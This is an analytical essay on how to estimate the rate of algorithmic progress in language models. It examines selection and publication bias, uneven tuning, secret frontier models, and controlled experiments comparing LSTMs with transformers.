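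One of Ho's reasons is that several methods give similar rates. This agreement is weak evidence against selection bias, because all the pretraining estimates in Ho's comparison come from observed models and could share the same bias. One of these estimates, a later one by Whitfill and two coauthors, is 3× per year, with an interval of 2× to 40×.

Ho's other main reason is a comparison of two OpenAI models. Gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, scores much higher on MMLU than GPT-3 did in 2020, with the same training compute. From this, Ho estimates that the compute needed to reach a given score fell by 2 to 5× per year. Comparing models from one company with equal compute avoids much of the problem. But converting the higher score into a compute saving requires knowing how MMLU scores rise with compute, and Ho takes this from other GPT models, whose algorithms also differ.

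### Ways to reduce the bias

Analysts can remove lasting differences between developers by giving each one its own constant, as Mertens and colleagues did. This leaves the differences between models from the same developer, which are larger. In their full sample, developers account for about 14% of the variation in scores, while 47% remains unexplained. If a company spends more compute on its most promising designs, the constants don't remove the resulting bias.

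Another option is to estimate the return to compute within model families. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* does this and finds a saving of about 6× per year. Estimating the return from all models together gives a saving of only 2.7×. The paper describes the lower figure as expected, because the pooled estimate credits some of the progress to compute.

The gap between 6× and 2.7× doesn't measure the bias Whitfill describes, which remains even after accounting for the date. Researchers could isolate that bias by fitting all the models with both compute and date, then comparing the estimated return to compute with the return within model families.

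Whitfill suggests two stronger remedies. Researchers can run experiments in which they assign the algorithms and compute themselves, or look for an instrument, something that changes how much compute developers use but has no other connection to the quality of their algorithms.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) applies the second idea to the related question of how easily AI companies can replace researchers with compute. It uses local wages as an instrument for the cost of researchers relative to compute. Wages would be a doubtful instrument for estimating algorithmic progress, since places with high wages may also attract the best researchers. A sudden chip shortage would change compute more directly, but it would not be a valid instrument if it also pushed developers to make their algorithms more efficient.

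## Publication bias toward successful models

Hidden differences in algorithm quality also affect which models reach the dataset. Researchers rarely publish ideas that failed. They tend to report their best run, tune their new method more than the methods they compare it with, and show the benchmarks on which it does well. Companies may withhold the scores or training details of their best models. The published models are therefore an unrepresentative sample of all trained models, a problem known as publication bias.

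Ho and colleagues do not list publication bias as a limitation. Experiments on language models give good evidence for several of these filters, but no study has measured how much they change the estimated rate of algorithmic progress.

### Unequal tuning

A network's score depends heavily on its hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate and the amount of dropout. Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, tested whether newer recurrent networks were better than the LSTM or only better tuned. They took two designs from 2016 with lower reported perplexities, the recurrent highway network and NAS (a network designed by automated search), and tuned both and the LSTM with the same software. The table gives perplexities for networks with 24 to 28 million parameters.

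| Network | Penn Treebank, earlier paper | Penn Treebank, equal tuning | WikiText-2, equal tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 | 65.9 |
| Recurrent highway network | 65.4 | 62.2 | 75.6 |
| NAS | 64.0 | 59.7 | 69.8 |

With equal tuning, the LSTM beat both newer designs. Under the scaling exponent of 1/45 from the first section, tuning improved the LSTM's result on Penn Treebank by as much as 6.2× more compute would, compared with 1.7× for the highway network and 2.1× for NAS. Melis and colleagues think the highway network gained less because its inventors had already tuned it more extensively, and they call such tuning "nearly unavoidable" when developing a new model. They could not rule out that their setup happened to favor LSTMs.

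The earlier papers had exaggerated the advantage over the LSTM but not the networks' scores, since all three scores improved. Adding up the gains that papers report over their baselines will therefore overstate progress. Ho and colleagues avoid this error by using each model's own score.

Tuning can still distort a trend in those scores. Early WikiText-2 results came from models tuned for Penn Treebank. Melis and colleagues found that a single-layer LSTM with Penn Treebank settings had a perplexity of 76.3 on WikiText-2, which fell to 65.9 when they tuned it on WikiText-2 itself. Without any new method, tuning gave an improvement equivalent to 4.7× more compute. Tuning one of their LSTMs took about 1,500 trials, but training compute figures usually count only the final run. If such searches became larger over time, part of the apparent saving in compute came from unrecorded compute used for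 tuning.

### Reporting the tuning budget

Which method performs best can depend on how many settings researchers try. In *Show Your Work*, Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019) trained two classifiers to judge the sentiment of sentences, trying 50 random settings for each. Logistic regression, a simple statistical method, was the better choice for anyone trying fewer than 10 settings, while a neural network was better for those trying more.

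They recommend that papers report the expected score of the best model for every possible number of trials, which researchers can calculate from runs they already have. Suppose five settings give perplexities of 60, 62, 64, 66 and 68. Someone who tries one setting at random should expect 64. For two trials, the expected score is the average of the lower value across all possible pairs of draws from the five results, with repeats allowed, which is 62.4. A paper that reports only the 60 doesn't show how the best score depends on the number of trials.

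In *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) proved that this estimate is biased and tends to make methods look worse than they are. Drawing two different results each time removes the bias and gives 62.0 in the example. But in a follow-up, *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*, Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021) compared three estimators and found that the two biased ones led to the fewest wrong conclusions about which model was better, apparently because they vary less.

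In 2019, tuning budgets were seldom available. None of 50 randomly chosen papers from a 2018 language processing conference reported everything that *Show Your Work* recommends. *Show Your Work* also estimated that matching one published result would take about 18 days on a GPU, which the original paper had not mentioned. In another paper, the baselines' tuning budget was too small.

Reporting the luckiest of several identical runs matters much less than tuning. When Melis and colleagues retrained their best models with different random seeds, perplexity on Penn Treebank typically varied by about 0.4. On the validation text, the runs their software had picked were about one standard deviation better than the average rerun. At a perplexity of 60, that improvement is equivalent to less than 10% more compute.

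### Gains that disappear in another codebase

In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) rebuilt dozens of proposed transformer variants in one codebase and trained them with the same settings. Most did not meaningfully improve performance. To check for programming mistakes, they contacted the inventors of 12 techniques, and all six who replied confirmed that the code was correct.

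Shared settings could put new methods at a disadvantage, so Narang and colleagues tried 25 configurations of one variant, the Universal Transformer. The best configuration lowered its loss from 2.40 to 2.265, still above the ordinary transformer's 2.182. They also argue that a useful improvement shouldn't depend on very particular settings. Most of the changes that did help were minor, made the model larger or slower, or had been developed in the same codebase.

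Newer studies find the same pattern. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) compares 11 optimizers, the procedures that adjust a model's parameters during training. It attributes many of the claimed speedups over the standard method, AdamW, to poor tuning in the original comparisons. The best alternatives were only 1.1× faster than AdamW for models with 1.2 billion parameters.

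Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1-3B*, tested 19 modifications at 1.2 billion parameters and measured average accuracy on 12 tasks. Six scored more than two standard deviations above the baseline, six scored more than two below it, and seven were in between. Only two of the gains remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests, and one of those two methods failed to train at 3 billion parameters with any of three random seeds.

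That correction may be too strict. All seven promising methods that finished training at 3 billion parameters beat the baseline by 0.9 to 1.7 percentage points. Zhao and colleagues also chose the modifications by hand and did not tune each one separately, so their failure rate may not hold across the literature.

Nearly all of the 19 modifications came from papers that claimed an improvement. If published results were a fair sample of everything researchers tried, more of those papers would have reported failures. Even if all 19 modifications were worthless, there would be a 62% chance that at least one would pass a test at the usual 5% level. If researchers publish only their successes, the literature will contain many such false positives, but nobody can count the failures that went unreported.

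Progress can continue even if most published ideas fail, because developers keep the few that work. Narang and colleagues found that a new activation function, SwiGLU, and a simpler form of normalization helped. Both were standard by 2026, and Zhao and colleagues included them in their baseline.

### Choosing the benchmark

A paper that tests a change only on the task it was designed for can report a success even if the change hurts performance on other tasks. In tests by Narang and colleagues, transparent attention, which was designed for translation, slightly raised the translation score, from 26.62 to 26.80, but lowered the average score on a set of language understanding tasks from 71.7 to 54.3.

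NAS may be an example from language modeling, since an automated search chose its design by its performance on Penn Treebank. Melis and colleagues compared single-layer models and found that NAS nearly matched the LSTM on Penn Treebank (59.7 against 59.5) but did clearly worse on WikiText-2 (69.8 against 65.9). They suspect that the design overfitted to Penn Treebank, although they did not test deeper versions.

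How much worse a variant looks also depends on whether it is judged by loss or by task accuracy. In experiments by Zhao and colleagues, a variant called Sigmoid Attention had a loss only 2.4% above the baseline, but its accuracy on the tasks was 16 percentage points lower. Such gaps occurred mostly in variants that changed how attention produces its output.

Ho and colleagues fix the benchmarks in advance, so model developers can't choose which ones the analysis uses, but developers can still choose whether to report their results. If they leave out a disappointing WikiText score, their model won't be in the dataset unless someone else tests it.

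### How the filters change the measured rate

Whether publication bias speeds up or slows down the estimated trend depends on how it varies with date and model size. Suppose that

ln L = constant − a·ln C − m·t − u

where L is the loss, C is training compute, t is the date in years and u is how much better the model is than the average for its size and date. The yearly rate of progress is m/a. Publication favors models with a high u, so the published models have a higher average u than all trained models.

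If that average is the same for every size and date, the constant absorbs it and the rate is correct. If it rises over time, the fit adds the rise to m and overstates progress. If it is higher for small models than for large ones, the measured exponent is too low and progress looks too fast. In this last case, the filter causes the negative relation between quality and size described in the previous section.

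As a hypothetical example, suppose the true exponent relating loss to compute is 0.05 and loss falls by 5% per year at fixed compute. The compute needed to reach a given loss then falls by a factor of e^(0.05/0.05), or 2.7×, per year. Suppose also that large models use 7.4× as much compute as small ones, which should lower their loss by about 10% (0.05 × ln 7.4). If large models are always published but small ones are published only when their loss is 5% below average for their size, the measured difference between the sizes is only 5%, which halves the estimated exponent to 0.025. The yearly fall in loss is still 5%, so progress appears to be e^(0.05/0.025), or 7.4×, per year.

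Other filters give different results with the same true rate:

| Models that appear | Measured exponent | Measured yearly fall in loss | Measured saving per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 0.05 | 5% | 2.7× |
| Only those 5% better than average | 0.05 | 5% | 2.7× |
| Small ones only if 5% better, all large ones | 0.025 | 5% | 7.4× |
| All small ones, large ones only if 5% better | 0.075 | 5% | 1.9× |
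| Required advantage rises by 1 point per year | 0.05 | 6% | 3.3× |
| Required advantage falls by 1 point per year | 0.05 | 4% | 2.2× |

A 5% advantage for small models is plausible. Ho and colleagues' preferred equation has a typical error of 0.22 nats, which is about 6% of a loss of 3.5. If these errors came entirely from differences in model quality and followed a bell curve, publishing only the better half of small models would give them an average advantage of 5%.

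Such a filter would have a smaller effect in the real dataset, because the models cover a much wider range of compute. About 80% of the models with known compute fall within a 25,000-fold range. If the advantage shrank steadily from 5% at the bottom of this range to zero at the top, the measured exponent would be too low by about 0.005. Correcting it from 0.022 to 0.027 would lengthen the halving time from 6.6 to 8.1 months.

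It is unclear whether publication bias is stronger for small or large models. Researchers usually need a good score to justify a paper on a small model, while a company that has spent millions on a training run may publish a mediocre result. But the company might instead abandon a disappointing large model without publishing the result.

How this bias has changed over time is just as uncertain. Larger searches and more competition between papers would raise the standard for publication. If this caused a fifth of the yearly fall in loss, the true halving time would be 8.3 months instead of 6.6. Preprints and model-sharing websites have the opposite effect, because they let anyone release a model that doesn't outperform existing ones.

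### Secret models at the frontier

Secrecy can remove the best models from a dataset instead of the worst, since companies often withhold the details needed for the fit and may not release a model at all. In *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) analyzed 92 models with published weights. They acknowledge that companies' decisions about which models' weights to publish probably affect their sample.

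A constant gap between secret and public methods does not change the trend. If public models are always one year behind, they still improve at the true rate. But if the gap grows from zero to one year over a four-year dataset, public models make only three years of progress in that time. A true rate of 2.7× per year would then be estimated as 2.1×.

Secrecy can also make progress look faster, because the missing models are probably large. In the illustration above, suppose their absence makes the average large model 2% worse in every year. The measured exponent would then fall from 0.05 to 0.04, and progress would appear to be 3.5× per year. The net effect therefore depends on the size of the missing models and on how secrecy has changed, and no study has measured either well enough to correct the rate.

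This problem is probably more serious for newer estimates than for the one by Ho and colleagues. Of the roughly 410 models they collected, at most 40 lacked the information needed for the equation. That count leaves out models with no published perplexity, but academic papers supplied many of the results from the period they studied. Estimates that cover frontier models after 2023 depend much more on results from a few companies.

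### Ways to reduce publication bias

Analysts can start by keeping the weaker models that papers do report. When a paper had ten or more models, Ho and colleagues left out minor changes and ablations (versions with one component removed or altered) that did not affect the parameter count. Including them would make the sample less selective. But researchers often tune their baselines poorly, so analysts should record whether each model was the proposed method, a baseline or an ablation. They could then check whether the gap between proposed methods and baselines has grown over time.

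Independent reproductions are a better check because the people running them have less reason to favor the new method. An analyst could compare the scores papers report with reproduced scores for the same models, year by year. A constant difference would not affect the trend, but if the difference grew, the analyst could use its growth to correct the trend. The reproductions should give every method the same tuning budget, because using the same settings for every method, as Narang and colleagues mostly did, may miss real gains from methods that need different settings.

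Researchers would have to report failed experiments themselves. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) proposes comparing the share of positive results in medical papers with the actual success rate in trial registries. If AI researchers registered training runs before starting them, the registry would show how many never lead to a published result. Such a registry may become more important as AI systems do more research. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) warns that systems that learn from a literature without null results could repeat its errors faster than people can correct them.

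Where the failures are unavailable, statisticians can model the filter. If f(u) is the distribution of quality among all trained models and w(u) is the chance that a model of quality u appears, the distribution among published models is

g(u) = w(u)·f(u) / ∫ w(x)·f(x) dx

The analyst can let w, the probability that a model is published, depend on the model's size and date, and estimate it together with the scaling exponents. But the data show only g, the distribution of published models. If a dataset has few bad models, researchers may have left them unpublished or never trained any, so the estimate of w depends on what the analyst assumes about f, the distribution of all trained models.

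Liu and colleagues tried a simpler correction called PET-PEESE, a standard method in meta-analysis (the statistical combination of results from many studies). Noisy studies are more likely to produce impressive results by chance, so the method relates each estimated effect to its standard error, then extrapolates to a standard error of zero. With this correction, they estimated that RoPE, a now common way of encoding word positions, raised accuracy by 1.5 percentage points and that a newer form of normalization raised it by 2.3.

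These corrected effects are for architectures, not for the rate of progress. The calculation compares about six benchmark tasks for each feature, not separate published studies, and it can't recover models that nobody reported. It would be hard to apply to perplexities on Penn Treebank or WikiText, because every model is scored on the same test set and the scores differ little in precision. For those datasets, it would be more practical to repeat the fit under several assumed filters, including one that is stricter for small models and one that tightens over time, and report the range of halving times.

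## Testing the estimate with controlled training runs

Researchers can run the kind of experiment Whitfill calls for by training an old design and a new one under identical conditions and measuring how much compute each needs to reach the same loss. If both models use the same training text, tokenizer and test, their scores are directly comparable. The researchers also know which algorithm and how much compute went into each model, and can report the runs that went badly.

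Retraining old designs at the size of recent frontier models would be extremely expensive, so controlled experiments use tiny models. Researchers can also test only a limited list of innovations, and because these experiments keep the training text fixed, they don't measure any progress that came from better text.

### Changing one component at a time

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports the main experiment of this kind. The researchers trained every model on C4, a collection of web text, with GPT-2's tokenizer and passages of 128 tokens. They started with a modern transformer of 3.6 million parameters and swapped one component at a time. For each version, they recorded the compute needed to reach a loss of 5.3 nats, the lowest loss that every version reached.

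| Change | Saving in compute |
|---|---|
| Normalizing before each block instead of after it | 1.87× |
| AdamW optimizer instead of plain gradient descent (SGD) | 1.67× |
| Rotary position encoding instead of sinusoidal | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU activation function instead of GeLU | 1.17× |
| Different learning-rate schedule | Under 1.05× |

The team then reverted four components at once, keeping the optimizer, to get a "retro" transformer close to the 2017 original. Multiplying the separate savings predicts that the modern version needs 3.55× less compute than the retro one, but the measured saving was only 1.33×. From an LSTM to the modern transformer, the predicted saving was 21.7× and the measured saving was 7.9×. They suggest that components from the same period work better together, so an old component hurts performance more in a modern network than in one from its own period.

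The size of this shortfall depends on the method of calculation. The figures above come from curves fitted across many model sizes, whereas individual training runs give 2.7× for the four changes and 5.9× for the whole step, which implies 2.2× for the step from the LSTM to the retro transformer. Multiplying the separate gains would then predict 7.8×, not far above the measured 5.9×. Combining gains from separate experiments probably overstates their total, but a threefold overstatement is not well established.

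### A gain that grows with compute

To see whether the savings depend on scale, the team trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million, tuning the learning rate separately for each design. They subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9 nats from the loss L and fitted a power law, L − 1.9 = A·C^(−α), to the best models at each level of compute C.

| Design | α | A |
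|---|---|---|
| Modern transformer | 0.093 | 86.2 |
| Retro transformer | 0.089 | 74.9 |
| LSTM | 0.067 | 39.7 |

The two transformers improve at nearly the same rate as compute grows, so the changes made after 2017 are worth about the same at every scale tested. The LSTM improves more slowly. If a transformer uses compute C, an LSTM needs G times as much to match it, where

G = (A_LSTM/A_T)^(1/α_LSTM) · C^(α_T/α_LSTM − 1)

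and T stands for the transformer. With the modern transformer's values, the exponent on C is 0.39, so the gain grows about 2.4× with each tenfold increase in compute. The team reports 7.9× at a total loss of 5.3 nats and 29× at 4.4. At the compute levels of 2017, the curves give 77×. The paper compares this with a 60× gain that it attributes to Ho and colleagues, but their published estimate for the transformer is 9.6×, with an interval that ends at 34.5×.

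### The total at 2023 compute

Another gain that depends on scale came from changing the balance between parameters and data. The 2020 scaling law led developers to favor large models, while the Chinchilla law calls for more training text. The team estimated this gain without training models, by assuming the Chinchilla law is correct and calculating the loss under each balance.

At 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the team's figure for 2023, the older recipe calls for about 50 billion parameters and 43 billion tokens. The Chinchilla recipe calls for about 6 billion parameters and 370 billion tokens at the same budget, and it can match the older recipe's loss with 3.7× less compute. By the same formula, the reduction in compute is only 1.2× at 10^20 FLOP but about 18× at 10^24. The team acknowledges that it's unclear which recipe many developers followed.

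The total combines three factors:

- 352× for moving from the LSTM to a transformer with the older balance of parameters and data.
- 3.7× for the new balance.
- 2.6× for changes that the team treats as equally valuable at every scale. Most of this is a 2× estimate from other papers for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token.

Together these give 3,360×, compared with 22,000× from the collected dataset. On a logarithmic scale, the first two factors account for 88% of the total. The average is 2.1× per year, or a halving time of about 11 months. This is well within the pooled interval of 1.7 to 22.5 months from Ho and colleagues.

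That leaves a gap of 6.5×. The team's upper estimate of 3× for better training data and the uncertain 1.68× for tokenizers would together explain about 5× of it. But a close match would mean little, because both totals are very uncertain. An earlier version of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* had a total of 6,930×, about twice the current one.

### What this means for the choice of models

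If gains grow with compute, there is no single rate of progress for a dataset to reveal. The rate depends on how much compute the included models used:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Gain over an LSTM | Average per year, 2012–2023 | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | About 20× | 1.3× | 31 months |
| 10^18 | 155× | 1.6× | 18 months |
| 1.3 × 10^22 | 3,360× | 2.1× | 11 months |

The middle row comes from a follow-up by the paper's lead author, Gundlach (2026), *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives a halving time of 13 months for the same 155× gain because it spreads the gain over 2017 to 2025. The longer period, starting in 2012, is the right one for comparing with Ho and colleagues, since the LSTM baseline represents what was available then.

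A sample of small academic models should therefore show slower progress than a sample of frontier models, even if everyone uses the same algorithms. Mertens and colleagues' results for major developers fit this pattern, though a low estimated return to compute inflates the gain they report for the larger models.

The choice of reference model matters just as much. If developers train the same mixture-of-experts design every year with 4.1× more compute than the year before, the historical growth rate that the team uses, the compute saving grows by about 63% per year relative to an LSTM but stays at 2× relative to an ordinary transformer. This may partly explain why the direct comparisons by Ho and colleagues gave such different halving times for different references, although loose matching and small samples could also be responsible.

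A trend over time therefore partly reflects growing compute. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes gives a hypothetical example in which the transformer is N times as efficient as the LSTM at the scale of 2018 and 10N times as efficient at the scale of 2025, and developers change only the amount of compute. Measured against LSTMs, algorithms would seem to improve another 10× over those seven years, or 39% per year (Byrnes says 50%). Byrnes concludes that the 8-month halving time is mostly an artifact of this kind. Byrnes also thinks that improvements to the core algorithm since 2018, apart from the transformer itself, probably total less than 10×.

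Ho and colleagues' method should not make this mistake on a sample that contains only transformers. If later models were no better than earlier ones at the same compute, a fit to transformers of different sizes and dates should find no progress. A reader raised this as an objection, since the dataset has many such transformers. But the dataset also includes LSTMs, and the main equation gives both architectures the same scaling exponents.

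If the common exponent is 0.080, halfway between the two designs, and compute grows 4.1× per year, the equation gives progress of about 1.26× per year while developers scale up an unchanged transformer, because it attributes part of the improvement to time. While they scale up an unchanged LSTM, it gives a decline of about the same size. The net error depends on whether more of the models come from the LSTM period or the transformer period, but even 1.26×, or 26% per year, is much smaller than the 63% per year from a direct comparison with LSTMs. Byrnes's argument is therefore stronger against direct comparisons than against the fitted equation.

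### How far the curves can stretch

In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho accepts that gains can depend on scale and that this may explain much of the measured progress. But Ho calls the extrapolation heroic. The LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, so the curves have to hold over another five orders of magnitude of compute.

The team tested this by changing the gap between the LSTM and transformer exponents by 25% in either direction. They held the loss at 10^16 FLOP at its measured value, and the total ranged from 485× to 35,860×, or 1.8× to 2.6× per year. The yearly rate is therefore less sensitive to this gap than the total is. Other evidence on whether architecture changes the exponent is mixed. The paper cites Droppo and Elibol (2021), who found steeper scaling for transformers than for LSTMs in speech models, and Hestness and colleagues (2017), who found little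 difference between architectures.

The total may be too low because it assumes that mixture-of-experts models have a constant 2× advantage. Forethought cites two papers in which this advantage grows with compute, reaching 7× at 10^22 FLOP in one and 20× at 10^20 FLOP in the other. Using 7× instead of 2× would raise the total from 3,360× to about 12,000×, and would also mean that progress continued relative to ordinary transformers.

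Gundlach also acknowledges, crediting Ho, that the team selected historically important innovations. These kept working as models grew. The experiment omits techniques that help small models but fade at larger scales, so it can't show how common they are.

### The choice of LSTM

A poorly designed LSTM would exaggerate the transformer's gain. The team followed the well-tuned recipe of Melis and colleagues but left out dropout, because removing it lowered one small network's loss from 6.5 to 5.9 nats. They also used one layer, because two layers did worse at every size. Both choices favor the LSTM, so careless design of the LSTM doesn't explain the gap between the two architectures.

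Tuning might still explain part of the gap between the LSTM and the transformer. Researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers, but the team found very little work on scaling LSTMs. The LSTM's training also passed error signals back through only 32 tokens, while the transformer could use all 128. The team acknowledges that better settings could narrow the gap or even change the exponents.

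The transformer's measured gain is relative to one particular recurrent design, and it would be very different if the comparison used a newer one. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) reports that the xLSTM, a redesigned LSTM, reaches a lower loss than the transformer for the same compute. The xLSTM came after the transformer, so it is the wrong baseline for measuring progress since 2012. But its results show that researchers might have improved recurrent networks if the transformer had never appeared.

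*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* raises the related possibility that algorithms favor large runs because developers expected to keep scaling compute. If compute had stopped growing, researchers might have put more effort into methods for small runs. If this is right, the slow progress at 10^16 FLOP partly reflects what researchers chose to work on.

### Better data and larger experiments

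The experiment leaves out better training data, which Ho thinks is one of the main sources of progress. Ho notes that GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years apart, have fairly similar designs. If efficiency improved 10× per year, which is Ho's best guess, the two models would differ in efficiency by a factor of about a million, and changes in design alone can hardly explain that. Ho also notes that capabilities rose in the year before the article without much growth in training compute. Better data explains this more easily than gains that depend on scale.

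Byrnes agrees that data matters for benchmarks but doubts that it explains Ho and colleagues' estimate, arguing that better data does little to lower perplexity on a fixed text. The results in *The Pile* suggest otherwise for WikiText, where the choice of training text changed perplexity by as much as 52%.

As with the architecture changes, multiplying the separate gains from data and model design overstates the total. In Patel and Han's larger experiment, the separate gains were 12.0× from data and 3.7× from model design, which multiply to 44×. But the measured joint gain was 1.57× per year, or about 15× over the six years from 2019 to 2025.

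The gain from data may not carry over to frontier models. Patel and Han suggest that small models benefit most from carefully filtered text because they have little capacity to waste, and Forethought cites a paper in which the benefit of filtering shrinks as compute grows. If so, small experiments overstate the gain from data while understating the gain from the transformer.

Another test uses the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a fixed loss as fast as possible. According to METR (2026), 36 contributors set 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026. Gundlach calculates a saving of 1.61× per year from this contest, close to the 1.58× from the team's curves at 10^18 FLOP. For 2019 to 2023, however, Gundlach gets 6.77× from the speedrun but 2.85× from the curves, and concludes that the paper probably missed some innovations.

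Neither comparison is strong evidence. The contest began in 2024, so the yearly rate depends on assuming that the contest's starting recipe represents 2019 and that progress was steady from then on. The 6.77× is that average rate applied to four years. METR also warns that the records include only the ideas that worked.

Patel and Han's oldest recipe is GPT-2, and the speedrun also starts from a transformer, so neither tests whether the LSTM keeps falling further behind the transformer. Training a single well-tuned LSTM with 10^19 FLOP on the original data would help test this. The fitted curve predicts a loss of 4.02 nats. If the LSTM instead improved as fast as the transformer beyond 10^17 FLOP, its loss would be about 3.78 nats.
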